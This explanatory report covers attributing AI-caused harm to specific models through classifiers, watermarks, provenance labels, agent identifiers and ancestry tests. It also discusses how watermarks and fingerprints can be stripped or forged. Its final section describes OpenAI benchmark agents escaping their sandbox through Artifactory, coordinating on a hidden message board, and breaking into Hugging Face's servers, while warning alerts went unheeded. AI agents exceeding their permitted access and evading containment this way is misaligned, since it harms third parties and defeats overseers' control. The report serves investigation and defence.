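Suppose an investigator has a test for one suspected model. The test gives a positive result for 95% of the attacks that used the model (its sensitivity) and for 5% of the attacks that didn't (its false-positive rate). The probability that a positive result is correct also depends on the share of comparable attacks that used the model, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

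If 10% of them use it, then out of 1,000 attacks:

- 100 used the model, and the test flags 95 of them
- 900 didn't, and the test flags 45 of those.

Of the 140 positive results, 95 are correct, or about 68%. If only 2% of attacks use the model, the test correctly flags 19 out of 20 and wrongly flags 49 out of 980, so a positive result is right about 28% of the time. In general,

P(model | positive) = (sensitivity × share) / (sensitivity × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

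On the scale used for the payroll breach, the same test result makes the claim "probable" in the first case but only "possible" in the second. Investigators seldom know the share, and a model's popularity with the public is a poor guide to it because attackers may prefer models that refuse less.

The 5% false-positive rate is also optimistic. In Ko and colleagues' hardest test, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini texts and 24.2% of GPT texts to Claude. Even if it never misattributed Mistral or Llama texts to Claude, its false-positive rate would average about 19% across those four families. With a sensitivity of 92% and the remaining attacks split equally among the four, a finding of "Claude" would be correct about 35% of the time if Claude were used in 10% of attacks, and about 9% of the time if it were used in 2%.

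If a second, independent test with the original error rates also came back positive, the 28% would rise to 88%. But two classifiers that read the same email aren't independent. If the intruder's model had been trained on the suspected model's outputs, both classifiers would probably make the same mistake.

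## Watermarks, provenance labels and agent identifiers

The classifiers in the previous section rely on habits of style that nobody designed, but developers can also mark a model's output on purpose. They can add a watermark, which is a statistical signal in the output that someone with the right key can test for later. They can also attach signed labels to files, or give agents identifiers to present when they act online. All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the model, so they help mainly with hosted models.

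### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced what is now the most widely studied design. With a secret key, it adds four steps to the writing of each token:

1. The software combines the key with the previous token to get a number that looks random.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
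3. It adds a small bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack", it writes "Obama" more than 99% of the time even when that token is red. So the text reads normally, and the signal builds up only where more than one token was likely.

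Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation. Suppose the payroll intruder's email has 200 tokens, 130 of them green, and the green list is half the vocabulary. Then z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

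Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which a 200-token text reaches with 129 green tokens. When they watermarked texts of that length from a small open model, the texts averaged about 160 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of them. Watermarks are much harder to detect in short messages. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the share is the same 65% as in the email, but z is only 1.9, and about 3% of unmarked texts would score at least that high.

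The formula assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. Repeated phrases violate that assumption because they get the same colours every time. The test could therefore wrongly flag a repetitive human document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

Unlike green lists, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, leaves every token as likely as before and uses the key only to decide which one the model draws. Claude's watermark is a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Normally a random number would decide between suitable next words such as "overcast" and "grey", but with the watermark, the key and the last few words decide. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves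 look just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise them afterwards. As with green lists, the detector checks whether the text follows the key more often than it would by chance.

### From detection to attribution

Each AI company has its own watermark key, so a positive result points to a company, whereas a key shared by all companies would show only that some AI wrote the text. Anthropic notes that its key can't show whether a different AI wrote a text, even if that AI has its own watermark. Separate keys largely avoid the open-set problem, because text from a model that nobody suspected should fail every company's watermark test.

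Checking a text with many detectors raises the risk of a false positive. If ten companies' detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, an unmarked email has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged by at least one.

A single watermark test can still be much better evidence than a classifier. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector for OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, found about 80% of marked 200-token passages on psychology, and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. If 2% of attackers' emails came from marked OpenAI models, a positive result on a 200-token email would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 28% for the classifier-style test in the previous section, which had a 5% false-positive rate.

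A positive watermark result doesn't identify the user. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the person, organisation or chat, and Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector doesn't reveal these either. A positive result also doesn't measure how much the model contributed to the harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the mark also flags text that Claude merely proofread. Anthropic is more cautious, saying that a few corrections may be too little to detect but that a translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. If the payroll intruder wrote the email in another language and had Claude translate it, the test would give the same result as if Claude had thought up the whole deception.

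### Signed labels on files

Images and other files can carry a provenance label as well as a watermark. The main standard for these labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. The AI developer's software computes a short digest of the file, adds a statement of how the file was made, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the file, it no longer matches the digest, and if they alter the statement, the signature is no longer valid.

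A signed provenance label is very hard to forge without the private key but very easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many programs drop it when they convert or save a file. A watermark is part of the content, so it is more likely to survive. OpenAI therefore uses both on images. It announced the combination and a public checking tool in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* in May 2026, and added SynthID watermarks to audio in July.

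Failing to find a mark doesn't rule out the company as the source. OpenAI warns users of the tool that a file without its signals may still have come from OpenAI, for instance because someone stripped the label, compressed the image or used a product that doesn't support marking.

### What the law requires

Text watermarks spread quickly in 2026 because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. This provision requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and systems already on the EU market had until December 2 to comply.

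The EU rule is about detecting AI-generated content and doesn't require a mark to name the developer. California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to supporting attribution. It covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment set its start date at August 2, 2026. It requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives, where feasible, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. These details would help an investigator, but the law doesn't cover text.

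Companies have complied with the EU rule in different ways:

| | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where text carries a mark | Worldwide, on supported models | In the EU, for eligible users | Only if the customer turns it on |
| Who can test for it | Approved bodies, such as regulators, police and researchers | Approved researchers and expert organisations | The same |

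The right-hand column shows a large gap in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The mark has to be turned on there, and an attacker has no reason to do that. Claude has a smaller gap. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not carry the mark reliably when software changes certain settings.

Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, welcomed the EU law but told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. Restricted access is less of a problem for police than for a victim. The payroll company would probably have to ask the police or an approved researcher to test the email, and the test would still depend on a detector built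 and run by the company that a positive result would implicate.

### What editing does to a mark

Both companies concede that editing weakens their watermarks. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. According to Rijo, detection of OpenAI's mark fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

Failing to find a watermark is weaker evidence if the text may have been edited. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a 200-token email came from ChatGPT in the EU, and the detector finds nothing. If nobody edited the email, the probability falls to about 17%, because the detector should catch 80% of such emails. If someone changed a quarter of the words, it falls only to about 46%. Investigators rarely know how much an attacker edited, so a negative result seldom rules a model out.

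Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, tested how well nine watermarks stood up to removal and to forgery, which means putting a developer's mark on text that its model never wrote. They generated the text with two open models and set every detector to accept 5% of unmarked texts by mistake, so a forgery rate near 5% is no better than chance. Four of the results show the pattern:

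| Watermark | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to the most damaging edit |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 6–9% | 66–68% |
| Green list set by the previous token | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| One fixed green list | 100% | 15–18% |
| KeyedLex, the researchers' own design | 33–56% | 53–60% |

"Signal" here means the detector's advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The SynthID detector could almost always pick the marked text out of a pair when the text was unedited. After losing two thirds of its signal, it would be right about 67% of the time.

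These numbers reflect a trade-off. If the hidden pattern changes with every few words, attackers can hardly learn it, but rewording disrupts it. A more stable pattern survives rewording but is easier to copy. Carmona and colleagues conclude that the kind of watermark companies now use resists forgery but is vulnerable to paraphrasing. They could test only the published version of SynthID, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public.

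That is probably the right choice for attribution, because a forged mark misleads investigators, while an erased one only leaves them where they were before.

### Forged marks

A forged watermark that only marks text as AI-written can embarrass a student or discredit a genuine document, but one that identifies whose AI wrote it can frame a developer. Carmona and colleagues call forgery the more damaging attack because it creates false evidence against a provider or a person. The victim of the original crime may sue the wrong company, and a developer that promised to suspend a product after a serious incident may suspend it over something its model didn't do.

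A high z-score does not protect against forgery. It means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the green tokens, but a forger puts them there on purpose. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 fraudulent emails came from one developer's model, and the detector finds the watermark in 16 of those. At a threshold of z = 4, chance would add only about 0.03 false positives among the other 980. But if attackers had forged the watermark on five of those other emails, 5 of the 21 marked emails, or 24%, would be attributed to the wrong company. A stricter threshold might not remove them, since a competent forgery can score as high as a genuine watermark.

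Some forgeries don't require learning the hidden pattern. *DualGuard* (2025) describes attacks in which someone adds harmful content to text that the model wrote. Enough of the original watermark survives for the detector to attribute the whole text to the model. Making a watermark robust to honest editing therefore also helps it survive this kind of tampering. SynthID's low forgery rates in the table don't cover this attack, because Carmona and colleagues measured forgers who wrote their own text.

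A mark alone supports a grade of "probable" at most. Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and warns that someone may have changed the content or combined it with other material. To establish the claim, investigators would need independent evidence, such as the same email in the provider's logs.

### Agents that identify themselves

An agent that browses a website or calls an online service may produce no text worth testing for a watermark, but it could identify itself when it connects. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) recommended identifying each instance, meaning one particular running system. An ordinary user account doesn't distinguish between two agents that work for the same user. Instance identifiers could also help show that an outsider had hijacked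 one of the agents, which matters for liability.

Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets an agent identify its operator to the websites it visits. The operator publishes a public key on its own website. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the site it visits checks the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. A valid signature shows which operator's key the agent used but not which model made the decisions, since an operator could switch models without changing the key.

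Websites can't easily turn away agents that lack identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that many services also deal with ordinary software, which has no identifiers, and that extending the system to all programs could be infeasible. The payroll intruder's agent could have passed as an ordinary program. Identifiers are more useful when a legitimate company's agent causes an accident, since the company has no reason to hide the identifier beforehand. Existing credentials, such as the keys software uses to log in to online services, already help in such cases.

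### Harms that leave nothing to mark

Watermarks can't help with the many harms that leave investigators no AI output to test. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on sabotaging a pump leaves physical damage but no text. A fraudster who reads a chatbot's script over the phone also leaves no text unless somebody records the call. In such cases, the provider may still have the conversation.

Commands run on a victim's server leave a record, but they have little room for a watermark. A command to list the files in a folder must take a particular form, and a program with the wrong word in it may not run. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on working code, although it can appear in the comments. The page of plain English in the payroll intruder's script might have been long enough to test for a watermark, if a watermarked model wrote it.

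The downloaded model probably had no watermark to begin with. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that people can run open-weight models without the software that adds marks, and can strip out marking built into the weights. They expect this to complicate attribution after incidents. (Fingerprints inside the weights are a separate technique, for recognising a model rather than its output.)

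Attackers who want to stay hidden have a reason to prefer unmarked models, while careless ones will keep using marked chatbots to write emails. If investigators count only the incidents in which they find a mark, the companies that mark their output will seem responsible for a larger share of the harm than they are.

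## Tracing open-weight copies and derived models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of what helps investigators trace a hosted model. It has no usage records, because the model runs on other people's computers, and it can't withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reversed the update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

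Users can also remove watermarks and safety filters, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from the Chinese developer Z.AI, accept that developers of open-weight models can't trace particular cases of misuse to a source.

Investigators may still be able to work out which published model a copy came from. The choice of ancestry test depends on what they have:

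| What investigators have | What the test examines | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' weights | Whether their internal parts line up | Nothing |
| A running system | Whether it answers like the suspected parent | Unrelated models for comparison |
| Only text | Whether it reflects the order of the training data | The developer's training records |
| A running system and a secret prompt | Whether it gives a planted response | Preparation before release |

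Each test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true.

### Comparing two sets of weights

If police seized the payroll intruder's rented server, experts could compare the weights on it with published ones. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues designed a test for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). A model's weights are set randomly before training, and the test's null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random draws.

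Each layer of a model contains thousands of small parts called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 57 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 57 of its parent. The test pairs the most similar units in the two models, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. With only ten units, a random pairing would match the original order about once in 3.6 million attempts.

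Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent, Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

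An attacker can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's output. A second version pairs the units twice, using two sets of numbers that an attacker would have to shuffle in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no guaranteed error rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs of models were distributed much as p-values should be. It still recognised a model after the researchers had replaced one of its main components and retrained that component from scratch. It also worked on pruned models, which are made smaller by deleting parts, and showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into a smaller Llama model.

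Fine-tuning can degrade simpler similarity scores more. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several methods on fine-tuned, pruned, compressed and merged models. Two parameter-based scores fell clearly for some fine-tuned models. But a lower score can still be good evidence if unrelated models score much lower. Earlier researchers had found the raw distance between two models' weights unreliable. Zhu and colleagues separated related from unrelated models by comparing that distance with the distances for shuffled copies.

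The test can't determine whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. If the intruder's copy and a hospital's chatbot were both fine-tuned from the same model, the test would link them, although neither came from the other.

### Querying a suspect system

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for cases where investigators can send prompts to a suspect system but can't see its weights. They send the suspect and its alleged parent the same random prompts and count how often the two give the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so they also count how often the suspect agrees with control models known not to be its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the alleged parent no more often than with that control. The test supports the alleged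 parentage only if it rejects the null hypothesis for every control.

The method was tested on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the ancestry links it reported were correct.

More prompts helped the test find more descendants, but also led to more false claims. If a suspect agrees with its alleged parent on a share μ of T prompts, and with a control on a share μ′, the test calculates roughly

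z = (μ − μ′) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

where m is the average of the two shares. Suppose they are 37% and 35%. With 1,000 prompts, z is 0.9, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 prompts, z is 2.9, so the difference is almost certainly real. But it may only mean that two developers trained on similar data. Poor controls cause the same mistake. With just four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the test's claims were correct in the more varied of the two collections.

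Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, later found a more practical weakness when they tested several methods on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, including merged, compressed and distilled ones. They measured how often each method scored a related pair above an unrelated one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues' test did so 98.8% of the time when every model received bare prompts, but only 55.6% of the time when each received prompts in its recommended format. Chat models normally add formatting to a user's words, and someone questioning a live chatbot usually can't remove it.

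Zhang and colleagues' own method, also called Stemma, selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. It then counts how often the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at a setting where it wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones.

Even that error rate is a problem in a wide search. If 10 out of 1,000 suspect systems descended from a model, Stemma would flag about nine of them and about ten others. Zhang and colleagues say Stemma should not be the sole basis for attribution. They also assume that nobody has altered the suspect system to evade the test, which an attacker could do by training it to answer differently on the public question set that supplies most of the questions.

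### Working from text alone

The payroll company has the commands and a page of English text, but no system to query. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use such text. It relies on the fact that models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Because developers normally shuffle their training data, an unrelated model should not reflect one developer's particular order. The method tests the null hypothesis that the suspect model or text is independent of that order.

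The effect is easiest to detect when the suspect model can be queried. The researchers measured the probability that a suspect model assigned to each training example and correlated it with the example's position in training. They tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. Some of the derivatives were made by averaging several fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The three derivatives that were hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting text than the models they were derived from. The test also strongly suggested that the documentation of a widely used Pythia model lists the wrong training data.

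When only a model's text is available, one version of the test looks for eight-token sequences in it that also occur in the training data, and checks whether more of them come from later training batches. Even for an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.025 only with 1.28 million. After 10% more training, the test needed about 19 million tokens to get below 0.05.

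Another version of the test retrains copies of the original model with the last part of the training data in a different order. If the suspect text is more probable under the original than under these copies, it probably came from the original. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, although a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments with tiny models, the test lost its power once someone had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as were in its original training data.

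The page in the payroll intruder's script might therefore be long enough for the test, if a model wrote it and the stranger's fine-tuning was light. But the company would need the developer's training records, which developers are often reluctant to disclose. A developer could run the test itself, though a positive result would implicate its own model. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the developer disclose the order of only some of the data, such as Wikipedia articles.

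### Fingerprints planted before release

Developers can also plant a fingerprint in a model before they publish it. In a common design, they train the model to answer secret prompts with secret responses, then later send those prompts to a suspect system. A system that doesn't descend from the marked model (the null hypothesis) would almost never give those responses. The test statistic is the success rate, the share of secret prompts that produce the planted response.

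Ordinary fine-tuning can destroy a fingerprint. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) fine-tuned three marked models on French conversations. Afterward, one older scheme failed on all three models, and another worked on only one, with a success rate of 40%. In *ImF* (2025), fine-tuning cut the success rate of the Chain&Hash scheme on a Llama 2 chat model from 100% to 50%. In *KinGuard* (2026), merging quickly erased Chain&Hash and another older scheme. Compression may do less damage, since the fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) still worked after the researchers stored the weights at lower precision.

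Each of these four papers reports that its own new scheme survives well, so independent tests would be more convincing. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) attacked existing schemes and defeated most of them almost every time, while barely reducing the models' usefulness. One attack recognizes secret prompts because they don't look like normal text, and blocks them.

A missing fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that a model is unrelated. Finding one is much stronger evidence that the model is related, as long as the developer has kept the prompt and response secret. Anyone who learned them could frame the developer by training a different model to give the same response.

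### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest case because the student model learns from the teacher's outputs and needn't share any of its weights. Researchers disagree on whether a distilled model is related to its teacher. Zhu and colleagues treat the two as independent, while Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes distilled models among the related ones.

A student model can also derive from two models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark built into a model's weights. The researchers had a watermarked teacher model write 40,000 texts, about 20 million tokens in all, and fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on them. The watermark then appeared in the student's writing. Comparing weights would trace this student to Llama, while the watermark would trace it to the teacher, and both findings would be correct. Students of an unmarked teacher triggered the detector slightly more often than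 the intended 1%, so an investigator would need to test such students too before relying on a positive result.

Without any mark, investigators have to infer distillation from behaviour. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test and explains that it is difficult with queries alone. Its method trains a stand-in to imitate each model's answers, then compares the stand-ins' internal workings. AI companies also try to catch distillation as it happens, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that major providers now run systems to detect it.

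In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and call this the "core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but say these companies broke the American providers' terms of use. The companies allegedly sent requests through several services at once, including resellers known as "transfer stations", which made the requests harder to trace.

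China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as smears the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The point that American companies also distil models responds to the charge of wrongdoing, but it doesn't settle whether these six companies did what the agencies allege.

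Providers' logs can show that someone collected a model's outputs, and perhaps who it was, but not how much a student model learned from those outputs or whether it would have been less capable without them.

### Descent and responsibility

Suppose an ancestry test proves that the payroll intruder's model descends from a well-known open-weight model. The original developer trained the open-weight model, but a stranger removed the refusals from a copy, and someone else may have trained that copy to break into networks. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified in many stages, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

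Investigators who have both the original model and the altered copy can run them on the same tasks to find out where the dangerous ability came from. Suppose the altered copy completes seven out of ten test intrusions. If the original also completes seven once its refusals are bypassed, the ability came from the original developer's training, and whoever altered the model only made that ability easier to use. If the original completes only one, most of the ability came from later training.

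The developer might still bear some responsibility in the second case. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can expect someone to remove them. But the developer can't choose who does so or see it happen. The person who weakened the safeguards may not have meant to, since Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode them.

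The case against the developer of a distillation teacher is weaker still. If someone distilled its hosted model without permission, the developer didn't release the student and may not know it exists. If the teacher's outputs taught the student to attack networks, the developer contributed to that ability but had no say in the student's safeguards.

In the payroll case, investigators could use the seized server to raise the claim about the model's family from "possible" to "established". They probably couldn't identify the stranger who removed the refusals unless that person had published the altered copy under a traceable account and the intruder had used it unchanged. In that case, the files on the server would be identical to the published ones, and investigators wouldn't need a statistical test.

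## Logs held by victims and developers: the Hugging Face intrusion

If someone's records show which model was running, investigators can identify it without inferring it from its writing or weights. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but couldn't tell which model was behind it. OpenAI had records that could identify the model, but took a week after the attack ended to discover that the agents were its own.

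OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages, and looked for material that would help them pass the test. No person told them to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories.

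### What the victim could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed but that together they still gained access. An ordinary script could have sent as many commands, but trying a new approach after each failure is more typical of an agent.

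Hugging Face couldn't identify the model, and didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an unrestricted open-weight one. Neither was right, because the agents ran inside OpenAI and most used a research model that only a small number of its staff could access. This is an example of the open-set problem, since outsiders had no samples of the research model's output and so couldn't have trained a classifier to recognise it.

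Hugging Face came closer to identifying the harness. It thought the harness was built for security research, and the agents were in fact working on a security benchmark. As in the payroll case, the attackers' behaviour was better evidence of the software and task around the model than of the model itself.

The log was also much better than most victims could expect to have. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published later in July. The agents had taken over a poorly secured sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from that base, used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, and matched those actions with its platform's records. The payroll company would have had to seize the intruder's rented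 server to get anything similar.

Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the log. The commercial AI models it tried first refused much of the work because the log was full of attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

### How the two companies matched their records

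On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach, which OpenAI's own models had carried out, had affected OpenAI's data. That date comes from the technical report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the contact on July 16, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

OpenAI already had records that might have warned it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use Artifactory to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was probing the research network, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as missed warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)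 acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The logs were not enough because the people who saw the early signs weren't deciding how to respond.

A new alert on July 19, about unusual activity by Artifactory accounts, finally led to a full investigation. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. The technical report treats these intrusions as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Without them, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role in that breach.

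On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found credentials for Hugging Face's systems in an account at another company, which the technical report calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of that company's users. Its password had leaked, and the agents had been using the account to store files for their attacks. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. The companies then found two more matches:

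| What matched | How the companies knew | What else could have explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | OpenAI found them in the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced them | A different intruder had obtained the same credentials |
| The address of OpenAI's Artifactory server | It appeared in Hugging Face's investigation | An outsider had hijacked the server |
| The Organization 1 account | Both companies came across it separately | Several intruders had used the leaked password |

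Each match has another plausible explanation, but all three occurring in unrelated incidents would be a strange coincidence. The technical report says the credentials raised the possibility that the two companies were investigating the same attack, and that OpenAI considered this likely by the end of July 20. On the scale used for the payroll breach, this was a change from "possible" to "probable" in a day.

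Neither company could have got that far alone. Hugging Face had the server's address, but this didn't prove who was responsible, just as the address of Karen's computer didn't in Lin's example. OpenAI had the credentials but didn't know that an intruder had used them against Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. The later technical report suggests that OpenAI would at least have found the credentials, since its own alert led to them.

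OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible for the intrusion. An admission like this is strong evidence, because the company had good reasons to deny it. The Record noted that the two companies' first accounts differed on how the attack began, with OpenAI mentioning stolen credentials and Hugging Face a malicious dataset. The technical report describes both methods. The agents first found users' credentials exposed online, and the next day uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets.

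### Dividing the work between two models

In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) blamed "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a more capable unreleased model. Forlini reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pointed out that the company had mentioned two models without saying there were only two. The August report says two models were involved and that the research model carried out most of the intrusion.

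Outsiders could not have worked this out from the attack, but OpenAI had a transcript for each agent, recording its actions and reasoning, and knew which model the agent ran on. The research model's agents found the exposed credentials, made the servers reveal secrets and carried out the main chain of intrusions. The technical report attributes a few smaller actions at Hugging Face to agents running on Sol:

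- One checked some exposed credentials and created a repository.
- Another repeated an exploit that the agents already had, on a different server, but failed to get wider access from there.
- A third copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one.
- A fourth read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

The last of these makes the division less clear. The agent running on Sol could read the rows only because another agent had found a credential and posted it on the message board. The logs can show that Sol's agent read the rows, but not how much of the damage would have happened if OpenAI had tested only one of the two models.

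The agents routinely shared information like this. They used Artifactory as a message board by creating folders whose names were the messages. They posted credentials, programs and results, assigned each other tasks, and sometimes handed over a dossier of findings when they were about to run out of computing budget. A successful step could therefore depend on the work of dozens of agents.

Even working out which agent had written a message was hard. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test runs had used the same Artifactory credential, so a record of its use didn't identify the agent. The later message board had no logins. Agents chose their own names, and one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unintended action. On July 13, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature could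 show that two messages came from the same agent, but not which model the agent ran on.

One model could also use what another had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a third OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory and used it to regain control of the service. The third model wasn't involved in the Hugging Face breach, but if it had been, listing each model's own actions would have understated how much the third model relied on the earlier agents.

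### An outside check on OpenAI's records

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

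The researchers estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol, although the researchers couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models. These are percentages of agents, so they don't show how much of the harm each model caused, because one agent that finds a working credential can contribute more to an attack than a hundred that try useless ones.

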